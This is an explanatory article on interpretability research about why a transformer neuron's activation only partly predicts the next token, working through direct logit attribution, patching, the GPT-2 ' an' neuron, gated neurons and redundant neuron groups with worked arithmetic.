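# Why a neuron's activation only partly predicts the next token in a language model

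## What connects a neuron's activation to the next token?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. Nearly all of today's models are transformers, which are stacks of layers, each containing thousands of simple units called neurons. Each neuron produces one number, its activation, at every point in the text. For a minority of neurons, the activation is obviously connected to the output. Such a neuron makes one particular word more likely, and its activation rises when the model is about to produce that word. One neuron in GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, does this for the word "an".

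A neuron's activation only partly predicts the next token. The model sometimes predicts the word associated with a neuron when that neuron is inactive, and it can also predict a different word when the neuron is highly active. In the first case, other neurons may be raising the word's score, or attention heads may be, which are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one point in the text to another. In the second, the neuron might raise the scores of other words along with its own, or later layers might cancel its effect. Distinguishing between these explanations takes some arithmetic, because a transformer computes its prediction by adding up a very large number of contributions, and the neuron's is only one of them.

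### How a transformer adds up a prediction

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, often with the leading space attached. It looks up each token in a table, the embedding, to get a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each position in the text then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, where it stays unless a later layer adds its negative.

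Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part. An attention head computes weights over the tokens up to the current one, takes a weighted sum of information from those positions, multiplies the sum by a matrix and adds the result to the current position's stream. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs add, as Elhage and colleagues showed by splitting the usual output matrix into one block per head. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) then processes each position separately, and its hidden units are the neurons. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the directions in which the neurons write to the stream cannot all be perpendicular.

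For GPT-2, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the output of an MLP layer as

W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where x is the stream after a rescaling step. It is easier to follow one neuron at a time. The neuron takes the dot product of x with its own input weights (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results), adds a constant, and passes the total through a fixed curve σ, the activation function. Out comes the activation. The neuron then adds this number times its output weights to the stream. Once training is over the output weights are the same for every text, so the neuron always writes along the same line, and only the amount varies.

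After the last layer, the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the normalised stream with a token's vector is that token's logit, or raw score. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the difference of their logits, so adding ten to every logit changes nothing. A single logit therefore means little by itself. In *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), even when GPT-2 was confident in its prediction, the winning token's logit was typically near −78.

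### One neuron's share of a logit

Since the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, a neuron's own contribution to a logit is a simple product:

direct effect = activation × congruence ÷ scale

Congruence is the dot product of the neuron's output weights with the token's unembedding vector, so it does not depend on the text. The scale comes from the final normalisation. LayerNorm, used in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of the residual stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned gain and offset. RMSNorm, common in newer models, does not subtract the mean. The mean subtraction, gain and offset can be folded into the neighbouring weights, but the division cannot, because the divisor depends on the whole stream.

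Suppose the activation is 3, the congruence is 2 and the scale is 4. The neuron then adds 3 × 2 / 4 = 1.5 to the token's logit. This multiplies the token's probability by about 4.5 relative to any other token whose logit the neuron doesn't change.

Splitting a logit into the direct effects of all components in this way is called direct logit attribution. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, applied it to prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" to see how much each attention head added to the logit of the right answer. Oskin uses the same sum but subtracts the vocabulary's average unembedding vector from the token's own, which removes any effect that changes all tokens' logits equally.

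The attribution can be wrong because researchers usually hold the normalisation scale at its value from the original run, although removing a component would change it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error for the attention heads in GPT-2 Small. On 1,000 texts of 512 tokens, they compared each head's attribution with its exact direct effect, which they calculated by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing the normalisation. The average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect. In a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the error was zero.

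That is a large error, but it concerns whole heads, and a single neuron usually changes the residual stream much less. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studies how GPT-2 completes a span of years with a later year. For the three most important neurons of one layer, it reports essentially the same pattern from fixed-scale attribution as from direct effects measured by intervention, with a difference only in magnitude. So fixed-scale attribution seems good enough for finding out which words a neuron promotes or suppresses, but the exact sizes it gives are less reliable.

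### Intervening on the neuron

Attribution describes what contributed to a prediction in a single run of the model. To learn what would happen if the neuron behaved differently, an experimenter has to change its output. Ablation replaces that output with zero, with its average, or with its value on some other text. For example, one could set the "an" neuron to zero and check whether the model still predicts "an". None of the three replacements is the natural choice, but the choice may matter little for this kind of test. When Oskin removed the main contributors to a prediction, all three replacements changed the same predictions to within seven percentage points of one another.

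Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, researchers can run the model on a sentence that calls for "an" and a nearly identical one that calls for "a", copy the neuron's activation from the first run into the second, and measure how much the difference between the two words' logits changes.

Both methods usually measure a total effect, which can differ from the direct effect in the formula above. The direct effect is what the neuron adds to the logit through the unembedding, with the output of every later component held fixed. The total effect also includes the changes the neuron causes in later components. If a neuron directly adds 1.5 to the logit of "Paris", and this causes a head two layers later to subtract 1, the direct effect is 1.5 and the total effect is 0.5. For a neuron in the last MLP layer, the two effects can differ only because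 of the final normalisation, but for neurons in earlier layers the difference can be large. In a model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small, Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 largest contributors to a prediction, and the token's logit fell by only 42 to 50 percent of the sum of their direct effects.

When components are removed, the token's lead over its strongest rival is a safer measure of the effect than the token's logit alone. Removing components shrinks the residual stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and all the logits grow together. On GPT-2, Oskin compared the drop in the token's raw logit with the drop in its lead over the strongest rival. The two measures gave opposite directions for the effect in 39% of cases at the median number of components removed, and in 45% at worst.

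### Why a real effect can leave a weak correlation

Studies of a neuron often begin by running the model over a lot of text and checking whether a word's score rises with the neuron's activation, which is simpler than intervening on the neuron. How strong should that correlation be if the neuron does cause the word's score to rise?

Treat the scale as fixed, which is roughly right across similar prompts (Chughtai and colleagues describe the variation in the stream's norm as slight), and write

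logit = u + R

where u is the neuron's own contribution and R is everything else. R contains all the other neurons and all the attention heads. It also contains the current token's embedding, which has a path of its own to the output: Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which can raise the score of "Obama" without help from any layer.

The correlation of two quantities is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations (SD). The covariance of u with u + R is Var u + Cov(u, R), and so

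correlation = (Var u + Cov(u, R)) ÷ (SD u × SD of the logit)

where the variance of the logit is Var u + Var R + 2 Cov(u, R). If the neuron's congruence with the token is positive, u is just the activation times a positive constant. Such a constant leaves a correlation alone, so the formula holds for the activation too. With negative congruence the sign flips.

Suppose u has an SD of 1 and R has an SD of 2. These values overstate the neuron's share of the variation, since they give one unit among many thousands half as much spread as all the others combined.

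| What the rest of the model does | Cov(u, R) | SD of the logit | Correlation of activation with logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tends to push the same way as the neuron | +0.8 | 2.57 | 0.70 |
| Varies independently of it | 0 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| Tends to push the opposite way | −0.8 | 1.84 | 0.11 |

In all three rows, raising u by one while R stays fixed raises the logit by one. The rows are not extreme cases, since a covariance of 0.8 here is a correlation of only 0.4 between u and R. At a covariance of −1, the activation and the logit are uncorrelated, and below −1 their correlation is negative, even though the neuron still raises the word's logit. The same causal effect is therefore compatible with almost any correlation, and a high correlation may be due more to R than to the neuron.

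Infrequent firing lowers the correlation further. Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points and found that about 1 to 5 percent of neurons recur from one model to the next. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation. Their inputs were mostly negative and occasionally very positive, so they were inactive most of the time. Such a neuron might add 3 to a word's logit at one position in a thousand and nothing elsewhere. Where it fires, it multiplies the word's probability relative to that of an unaffected word by about twenty. Over the whole text, however, the SD of u is about 0.095, and with an independent R of SD 2 the correlation is below 0.05. It would be much higher in a sample of texts chosen for containing the word.

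Other neurons and heads that promote the same token contribute to R. If they respond to the same contexts as the neuron, they make the covariance positive, and the correlation overstates the neuron's own effect. If they respond mainly in contexts where the neuron is inactive, the covariance may be near zero or negative. Later layers that cancel the neuron's output make the covariance negative, but it can also be negative without cancellation, for instance when the neuron tends to fire in contexts where the rest of the model already disfavours the token. Distinguishing these two cases requires changing the activation and checking whether R changes, rather than only observing the model. The neuron's effects on other tokens influence this token's logit only through later components that respond to them, but they also affect its probability through the softmax.

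### Activations that go negative

So far, a high activation has meant a push and a low one has meant no push, which is roughly right for GPT-2. The output of its activation function, GELU, nearly equals the input when the input is large and positive. For negative inputs, the output stays close to zero and never falls below about −0.17.

Most recent models use a gated design instead. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) describes one version, SwiGLU, as standard in many open models and names Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among them. A gated neuron has two vectors of input weights where GPT-2's has one, and it multiplies the two readings together:

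activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish is a curve much like GELU, with no upper bound. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that two small SwiGLU models performed worse when large positive gate values were suppressed. The other factor, w_in · x, is not passed through a curve, so it can take any positive or negative value. When the gate value is large and positive and this factor is strongly negative, the activation is strongly negative, and the neuron subtracts its output weights from the stream instead of adding them.

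One neuron can therefore promote a token in one context and suppress it in another. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) gives an example from OLMo-7B. The neuron's output weights point away from the token "when", so negative activations promote the token and positive ones suppress it. Its activations ranged from −6.14 to 2.67 in a sample of 20 million tokens. Many of the neurons examined in the paper are more lopsided. The activations of one that promotes "review" ranged from −2.25 to 13.75.

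Oskin counted how many of the components carrying a prediction had a negative activation at the time, and found 48% in Llama-3.2-1B and 47% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, both gated, against 0% in GPT-2. A figure near half is unsurprising because, as Gerstner and Schütze point out, reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged, so there is no obvious reason for training to produce one version more often. The sign of an activation therefore has no meaning until one multiplies it by the congruence. Oskin also amplified individual components to test whether the tokens favoured by their output weights rose. For components with negative activations, they rose only 4% of the time in the Llama model and 11% in the Qwen model. Taking the sign into account correctly predicted the direction of change 96% and 97% of the time across all components.

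The sign of a neuron's activation is easy to correct for when it is nearly always the same, but harder when the neuron often fires with either sign. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) describe a neuron of the second kind in the last layer of OLMo-7B, whose output weights line up with the token "again". In 67.7% of its activations, the gate was positive and the second factor was negative, so the neuron lowered the score of "again". In the strongest of these cases, the next token was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". Gerstner and Schütze had expected the two factors to agree in sign and the activation to be positive most of the time, because the neuron's two input vectors resemble each other.

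The neuron does promote "again" where the word fits, for example after "once". These cases fall among the 17.34% of activations where both readings are negative and the gate value is slightly below zero. Other work suggests that such small negative values matter. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that, in a small share of neurons with unusual input distributions, reversing the sign of slightly negative outputs did more harm than setting them to zero. In the "again" neuron, slightly negative gate values produce only modest positive activations. The largest positive activation came on "door", in a text that continued with "often", so ranking texts by activation would put "door" first and "once" far down the list.

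## How closely does the " an" neuron track its token?

The "an" neuron comes from *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, Joseph Miller and Clement Neo's 2023 write-up of their hackathon project on how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an". The right choice depends on the first sound of the next word, which the model has not produced yet because it outputs one token at a time. Miller and Neo did not fully answer the question, which other researchers have since taken up, but they found a single neuron that matters a great deal to the choice. Its activation matched the model's predictions well but not perfectly, and the four explanations come from their list of possible reasons for the mismatch.

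### The apple tree and the lemon tree

Getting GPT-2 to prefer " an" was surprisingly hard. (The token includes the leading space, and "an", " An" and "An" are separate tokens.) Miller and Neo gave up on GPT-2 Small and moved to GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, numbered from 0. The prompt that worked began with a sentence about climbing a pear tree and picking a pear, then continued with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave " an" a probability of 64%. Without the pear sentence, it preferred continuations such as "picked up".

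They first used the logit lens to find where in the model this preference arises. This technique applies the unembedding to the residual stream between layers, as if the model ended there, which gives provisional logits at each depth. Over roughly the first 30 layers, the logit difference between " an" and " a" moved towards " a". After the MLP of layer 31, it jumped towards " an". They interpreted the early movement towards " a" as a sign that the earlier layers predict an article, and " a" is the more common one.

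They then used activation patching. Changing "apple" to "lemon" gave a second prompt, for which the model predicts " a". They copied activations from the apple run into the lemon run, one layer at a time, and measured

recovery = (patched difference − lemon difference) ÷ (apple difference − lemon difference)

where each difference is the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a". A recovery of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the apple result. Suppose the difference is +1 on the apple prompt and −2 on the lemon prompt. A patch that brings the lemon difference up to −0.5 has recovered 50% of the gap, and yet " a" is still ahead. Recovery therefore doesn't tell us which article wins.

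Two MLP layers stood out, layer 0 and layer 31. Layer 0 matters for almost everything GPT-2 does, perhaps because it works as an extension of the embedding, so layer 31 was more interesting. Attention layer 26 appeared to bring information about "apple" to the position of "picked". Miller and Neo next patched the neurons of MLP layer 31 individually. Patching neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the logit difference, and patching the whole layer recovered 49%.

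One reader of the post asked where the rest of layer 31's effect came from, since the logit lens graph seemed to show the layer adding about 1.5 to the difference and the neuron seemed to account for only about 0.4. The reply was that the first graph showed absolute logits and the second showed recovery, so their scales were different. On the recovery scale, the rest of the layer was "entirely unhelpful". That is true of its total, but some of the layer's other neurons may still have pushed towards " an" while others pushed back by about as much. A neuron that writes the same amount in both runs also doesn't register in the recovery, however much it contributes to " an".

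In the logit lens, layer 31 seems to account for the whole effect, yet patching it recovers only half of the difference. The results can differ because the logit lens follows a single run, while patching compares two. The authors guessed that the MLP of layer 33 adds a lot to the logit of " a" in the lemon run and that patching layer 31 doesn't change this very much, but they did not test the guess.

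### Ten million tokens of ordinary text

A neuron that matters in one sentence about apples might do something different in other text, so Miller and Neo first checked Neuroscope, a website that shows the 20 texts from a large dataset that most strongly activate each GPT-2 neuron. In this neuron's strongest examples, the next token was " an". They then ran the model on about 10 million tokens from The Pile, a varied public collection of text, and recorded the neuron's activation at every position. They grouped the positions into activation bins of width 0.2 and calculated how often " an" was the model's top prediction in each bin.

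The share of positions where " an" was the top prediction rose with the neuron's activation until it reached 100%. In the comments, Miller and Neo said " an" is almost always the top prediction once the activation reaches about 10. Below that, the rise was noisy. Some of the noise may come from small samples, because high activations are rare. In a bin of ten positions where the true share is one half, the observed share has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Miller and Neo instead suggested that other mechanisms in the model might also contribute to " an", or that other logits might rise along with it.

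The model predicted " an" about 1,500 times in this test, but the token occurred about 12,000 times. Even if all those predictions were right, the model's first choice was wrong at least 10,500 of the times " an" came next. Miller and Neo thought smaller models may fall back on " a" because it is more frequent.

The model's probabilities may be accurate despite this shortfall. Suppose that in 100 contexts the model accurately gives " a" a 50% chance and " an" a 30% chance. About 30 of the texts will continue with " an", even though it is never the model's top prediction. Neuroscope's examples show which token actually came next, while the graph shows what the model predicted. If the neuron has a low activation before an " an" that the model did not predict, it is still tracking the model's predictions correctly.

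Counting top predictions is also a coarse way to measure a neuron's influence. Suppose " an" would have a probability of 5% without the neuron. If the neuron adds 1.5 to the token's logit, that probability rises to about 19%. When " a" has most of the remaining probability, this position still counts as a failure in the graph, although the neuron has nearly quadrupled the probability of " an".

In other ways the graph probably overstates the neuron's own effect. Replying to another comment, the authors reported that its input weights are also strongly congruent with " an", though less so than its output weights. The neuron therefore tends to fire when the residual stream already points towards " an", which is the case of positive covariance. It then amplifies that signal, so they called it at least partly a "signal boosting" neuron. The stream starts to line up with the input weights around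 layer 16, and no single earlier layer is responsible for most of the increase. Gerstner and Schütze describe something similar for the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B: in the contexts where it promotes "again", the word already ranks high.

### Searching for neurons by congruence

Patching alone doesn't show that the neuron promotes " an" directly. The neuron could have changed the logit difference by lowering " a", or by triggering a neuron in a later layer that raises " an". Miller and Neo therefore calculated its congruence with every token in the vocabulary. Its congruence with " an" was far higher than with arbitrary tokens such as " any" and " had", and the few other outliers included "An", " An" and "an", so the neuron writes directly towards its token. It was also the most congruent with " an" of all the neurons in the model by a wide margin, though some others had fairly high values.

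They then tried to reverse the procedure and use congruence to find neurons that predict a token. For each token, they measured how much more congruent the top neuron was than the second. They reasoned that if the gap was large, the model would have to rely on the top neuron whenever it predicted the token, so that neuron's activation should closely match the predictions.

Miller and Neo tried neuron 1921 in layer 28, the one for " though", and its graph was much messier than the one for " an". The neuron also predicts " however", so whenever it fired and " however" came out ahead, the graph counted a failure for " though". The same should happen to some extent with the " an" neuron and the capitalised variants of its token. Miller and Neo weren't sure why that graph was cleaner, but suggested that the capitalised tokens are too rare to matter and that the neuron's congruence with "an", without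 the leading space, is noticeably lower.

The lead over other neurons says nothing about other tokens, so they added a second condition. A pair now qualified only if the neuron was the most congruent one for the token and the token was also the most congruent one for the neuron. They scored each qualifying pair by multiplying the two leads:

score = (lead over the next neuron) × (lead over the next token)

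For example, suppose a neuron has a congruence of 10 with its token. If the next-highest neuron for that token has 7 and the neuron's next-highest token has 6, the score is (10 − 7) × (10 − 6) = 12. If the next-highest token has 9.8 instead, as might happen with two near-synonyms, the score falls to 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Because the score multiplies the two leads, a pair can't score well on one alone.

Miller and Neo plotted the five highest-scoring pairs of token and neuron in the same way as " an", and in all five the token's share of top predictions correlated strongly with the neuron's activation. The top pair was the token "i" and neuron 4142 in layer 33. Another pair was "an" without the space and neuron 4549 in layer 34, a different neuron from the one for " an".

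The search can also miss useful neurons. A few odd tokens had very high congruence with many neurons. A tentative explanation is hubness, the tendency of a few points in a high-dimensional space to be close to many others. If one of these tokens is a neuron's most congruent token, the search cannot pair that neuron with an ordinary word, even if it is the model's main neuron for that word.

Commenters also questioned the use of the dot product, and one asked why Miller and Neo hadn't used cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors and so compares only their directions. The commenter argued that the length of a neuron's output weights is somewhat arbitrary, because the model could double the input weights, halve the output weights and compute the same thing. Miller and Neo answered that if two neurons' output weights point in exactly the direction of "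 an" and one neuron's weights are 100 times larger, that neuron will have 100 times the impact on the logit.

Both points are right, but the reply assumes that the two activations are equal. Congruence gives only the effect per unit of activation. A neuron with a congruence of 4 and an activation of 1 adds less to the logit than one with a congruence of 1 and an activation of 8. The commenter later noted that the exact trade-off between input and output weights fails for GPT-2's GELU, but it roughly holds for large positive inputs. Neo conceded that they had not looked much at the input weights, and suggested multiplying congruence by the average squared input weight. Measuring the activations on real text would be more direct. The choice of measure affects which neurons the search finds, since a neuron with modest output weights but large activations can be important to a token and still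 rank low on congruence.

### One prompt pair and five selected neurons

The project started as an entry in a 48-hour hackathon, which Neo submitted as *We Discovered An Neuron*. Neel Nanda, who had built Neuroscope, was one of the judges. He found the patching convincing but considered the rest weaker evidence. He asked how much of the neuron's effect passed through later layers and how many other things the pair had tried. He also asked for a replication on other models.

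A commenter called scasper raised a similar worry about the published post, arguing that the contrast between " a" and " an" was convenient to study and that someone who tried many simple contrasts would eventually find one with a neatly matching neuron. The authors replied that it was the first thing they had investigated. In a reply collected in *All of Clement Neo's Comments + Replies*, Neo explained that they wanted two prompts whose top predictions were known to be " an" and " a", so that they could measure with each patch how far one part of the model moves the choice. He accepted that this establishes the neuron's importance only for that prompt, and said this was why they also examined the larger dataset and the output weights.

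Later work on circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task, suggests that he was right to be cautious. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tests GPT-2 on making a verb agree with a singular or plural subject, using the circuit for one pair of prompts on another pair. For a pair of sentences about senators, switching to the other pair's circuit lowered the score from 0.336 to 0.257. For a pair about teachers, the score fell from 0.072 to −0.224, which means that patching moved the model in the wrong direction. These circuits contain hundreds of parts, and two samples show only that such a reversal is possible. A single neuron with high congruence is less likely to reverse, because its direct push always follows the sign of its activation, but the size of its effect could easily differ between prompts.

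The choice of the second prompt also affects what patching can detect. Since "apple" and "lemon" both call for an article, patching between them cannot detect the components that make the model predict an article at all. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), how researchers corrupt the input can materially change the patching results, and therefore the circuit they recover. Patching one component at a time can also miss effects that depend on two components changing together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) derives which of these interactions are undetectable in simplified cases, although in its tests on GPT-2 Small and two Qwen models, patching was never completely insensitive to the interactions it considered.

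The test on The Pile is better evidence that the neuron tracks " an" in general, because Miller and Neo did not choose the texts for containing the word. It is still only an observation that high activation goes with the prediction across many contexts, as the graph shows. Patching complements it by showing that the neuron has an effect in one context.

The five pairs are harder to generalise from because GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and these five had the highest scores on a measure designed to find clean cases. They show that activation and prediction can match closely for more than one neuron, but not how quickly the match worsens as the score falls. Measuring that would require sampling pairs from the whole range of scores. The " though" neuron suggests that the match can worsen a lot when a neuron promotes more than one token. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo,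 Cohen and Barez, 2024), a follow-up on how attention heads activate such neurons, reported that when highly congruent neurons are very active, their token is typically the top prediction, but it covered only the strongest activations.

### Four explanations and two kinds of error

Miller and Neo ended by asking whether congruence really measures how far a neuron predicts a token, and answered that they didn't know. They gave four reasons why even a pair with a high score might not always correlate:

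1. Several less congruent neurons could predict the token together.
2. Attention heads could predict it.
3. The activation could go along with higher logits for other tokens as well, so that the token's logit rises and its probability does not.
4. Later layers could write in the opposite direction and cancel the neuron's effect.

They offered these as possible explanations and did not test any of them, but they had hints for two. Other neurons were fairly congruent with " an", which fits the first explanation, and the " though" neuron's promotion of " however" fits the third.

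The explanations account for different failures. A miss occurs when the model predicts the token while the neuron is inactive, and a false alarm occurs when the neuron is active but the model predicts another token. In the table below, the total of 10 million positions and the 1,500 predictions of " an" come from the test on The Pile, and the other numbers are invented for illustration.

| | " an" is the top prediction | Another token is the top prediction |
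|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 1,000 | 1,000 (false alarms) |
| Neuron quiet | 500 (misses) | 9,997,500 |

A graph like Miller and Neo's shows the share of " an" predictions at each level of activation, so it compares the numbers within a row. The share is 50% in the active row, where the false alarms are obvious. It is 0.005% in the quiet row, which looks like zero on any graph, even though that row contains a third of all the " an" predictions. The curve can therefore climb to 100% even if the neuron plays no part in many of the model's predictions of its token. Finding the misses requires starting from the 1,500 predictions and checking how active the neuron was at each.

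The numbers also depend on the activation threshold above which the neuron counts as active. Raising the threshold removes false alarms but adds misses, and a threshold of 10 would leave almost no false alarms.

The neuron's activation sometimes fails to predict " an", mainly because of other neurons and attention heads. The token can also be the model's top prediction without an especially high score if the other tokens' scores are low.

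False alarms, where the neuron activates but the model predicts another token, come mainly from competing logits and cancellation. Another token may have a higher logit because the neuron promotes it too, as with " however", or because other components promote it independently. In both cases, the neuron can raise the logit for " an" by its full direct effect without making " an" the top prediction. Cancellation leaves the logit for " an" lower than the neuron's output would suggest.

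## Is one prediction spread over many neurons?

Miller and Neo's first explanation was that several neurons might predict a token together, each less congruent with it than the token's most congruent neuron. Each neuron's activation would then correlate only weakly with the token's logit. The strength of the correlation would depend on how many neurons there are and how often they fire together.

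Suppose N neurons contribute to a token's logit and nothing else does. Their contributions vary equally from text to text, and any two of them have a correlation of c. The correlation of one contribution with the whole logit is then

correlation = √((1 + (N − 1)c) ÷ N)

If each contribution has a variance of 1, its covariance with the sum is 1, for itself, plus c for each of the N − 1 others. The variance of the sum is N times this covariance, because it adds up the covariances of all N contributions with the sum. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of the contribution and the sum gives the formula.

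| Number of neurons | c = 0 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.71 |

If sixteen neurons vary independently, each correlates with the logit at only 0.25, although together they determine it completely. If they tend slightly to fire together, with a pairwise correlation c of 0.2, the figure doubles to 0.50. Adding more neurons then lowers it only slightly, towards √c, or about 0.45. With a hundred neurons of equal size, removing one takes away a hundredth of their total, yet its activation still correlates with the logit at 0.46. A moderate correlation is therefore poor evidence of how many neurons contribute to the logit.

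### Neurons that promote the same tokens

Gurnee and colleagues found families of neurons in GPT-2 that could share a single prediction. They compared each neuron's output weights with every token in the vocabulary, and called it a prediction neuron if most tokens scored near zero and a small group of related tokens scored far higher. One in GPT-2 Medium promotes the whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years. Prediction neurons become common after about the middle of the model, and several often promote the same group of tokens. Suppression neurons, which lower the logits of such a group, outnumber them in the last layers.

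The redundancy surprised Gurnee and colleagues, since one neuron with doubled output weights could replace two identical ones. They considered several explanations. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, might spread a computation over several neurons, and some neurons might be left over from an earlier stage of training. But very few neurons had nearly identical weights, which favours two other explanations. Neurons that seem alike on common inputs might respond to different rare ones, or they might form an ensemble, in which each neuron detects the same thing with its own error and the errors partly cancel when summed.

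The same arithmetic shows how much combining neurons helps. Suppose each neuron's contribution is a shared signal plus an independent error, and the signal makes up 20% of the variance. Any two contributions then have a correlation of 0.2, and each has a correlation of 0.45 with the signal. The sum of sixteen contributions has a correlation of 0.89 with the signal, so it is a fairly reliable estimate of whether a year comes next, even though none of the sixteen neurons is reliable alone.

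Gurnee and colleagues did not measure whether the errors are independent, but Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, measured something related for rare tokens. They replaced the activation of each neuron in the final layer with its average activation, one neuron at a time, and found that about 1% of the neurons affected the model's loss on rare tokens far more than the rest. They then counted how many independent directions it takes to describe 95% of the variation in this group's activations. In GPT-2 Large, it took 0.77 directions per neuron, against 0.82 for randomly chosen neurons. The widest gap was in Pythia 2.8B, at 0.72 against 0.89. The neurons in the group fire together more than randomly chosen neurons do, but they are far from being copies of one another. This result can't be used to calculate c for any particular token, because the group affects rare tokens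 in general.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark tested how well neurons predict one specific ending, "ing". They collected 24-token passages, half of which were followed by "ing", and picked 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons. They trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to tell from the activations whether "ing" came next. Some probes used a single neuron, and others used groups of the most accurate neurons. Every single-neuron probe did worse than every group probe, and probes using groups of prediction neurons did better than the model's average accuracy.

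The probe beat the model, but it had an easier task, because it answers a yes-or-no question while the model has to pick one token out of tens of thousands. A probe also learns its own weight for each neuron, whereas in the model a neuron's direct effect depends on its congruence with the token. Still, the test shows that the neurons carry partly different information about the coming "ing", which is necessary for an ensemble. Lad and colleagues also deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept most of their predictions unless the change affected the first layer or, in Pythia, the last one. This suggests voting among many parts, but it is only indirect evidence about individual neurons, since a layer contains thousands of them.

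If single neurons are unreliable predictors, they should make both errors described earlier, misses and false alarms. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) measured both for a narrow task, closing the right number of parentheses in a line of code. Each run of one to four closing parentheses is a single token. They counted a neuron or attention head as promoting a token if its output gave that token a logit at least half as large as its highest logit for any token. Recall is the share of cases needing a token in which the component promotes it, so low recall means many misses. Precision is the share of the component's promotions that are right, so low precision means many false alarms.

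Most components had low recall and precision. A few had high recall, but none had high precision. In CodeLlama-7b, 852 neurons ranked the correct token above the other three at least 70% of the time for one of the four tokens. Six did so for two tokens, and none did for more. The whole model averaged 96% on the same task. Rai and colleagues concluded that many unselective components combine to produce the prediction. They used one prompt template for each of the four tokens and varied only the number in the code, so the neurons might look more or less selective on ordinary code.

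Removing neurons is a stronger test than reading their activations. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, November 2026) describes a group of neurons that deals with the word after "an". This is nearly the reverse of Miller and Neo's problem, because the article is already in the text and Llama-3.1-8B must choose a word that begins with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues used ten million prompts to find neurons that repeatedly matter together, and found six for this behaviour, each in a different layer.

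They tested the group on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". The model's top token had an average probability of 0.57, and setting all six neurons to zero changed it by 0.42 on average. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. They then kept the group and four neurons that matter for a large share of all prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those six layers. The top token's probability changed by only 0.08.

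Removing any one neuron in the group had almost no effect on the prediction, but removing several began to disrupt it. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. All six neurons are in the first half of the model, so they probably work mainly by influencing later layers, and a search by congruence could easily miss them.

It is less clear how common such small groups are. Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of new prompts, and of twelve or more layers in 3.3%. The other predictions may involve more neurons, or the search may have missed the groups responsible.

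### Counting the components behind one prediction

Oskin instead started from single predictions and counted the components each one depends on. A component is either a neuron or one of the 64 channels in an attention head's output. Oskin trained the main model from scratch with the GPT-2 Small architecture. It has 46,080 components, four fifths of them neurons. The counts below are medians over predictions in which the top token had a probability of at least 30%.

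The first step uses direct logit attribution. Oskin ranked the components by their contributions to the predicted token's logit, from largest to smallest, and counted how many it took to reach 90% of the total. The count depends heavily on how the total is defined, because many contributions are negative. The total can be the net sum, where negative contributions subtract from positive ones, the sum of only the positive contributions, or the sum of all the absolute values.

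In an invented example, ten components each add 1 to the logit, 1,000 each add 0.05, and another 1,000 each subtract 0.05. The small contributions cancel, so the logit rises by 10.

| 90% of which total? | Components needed in the example | Components needed in Oskin's model |
|---|---|---|
| Net | 9 | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 890 | 11,974 |
| All contributions, ignoring signs | 1,790 | 23,971 |

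In the example, nine large components supply 90% of the net total. The positive contributions alone add up to 60, and reaching 90% of that (54) takes all ten large components and 880 small ones. Ignoring the signs raises the total to 110, so 90% takes hundreds more components. Oskin's model has even more cancellation, because the contributions against the predicted token were typically twenty times as large as the net. The choice of 90% matters little for the net count, since raising it to 99% increased the count by only 16 to 25 percent in the five models where Oskin tried it.

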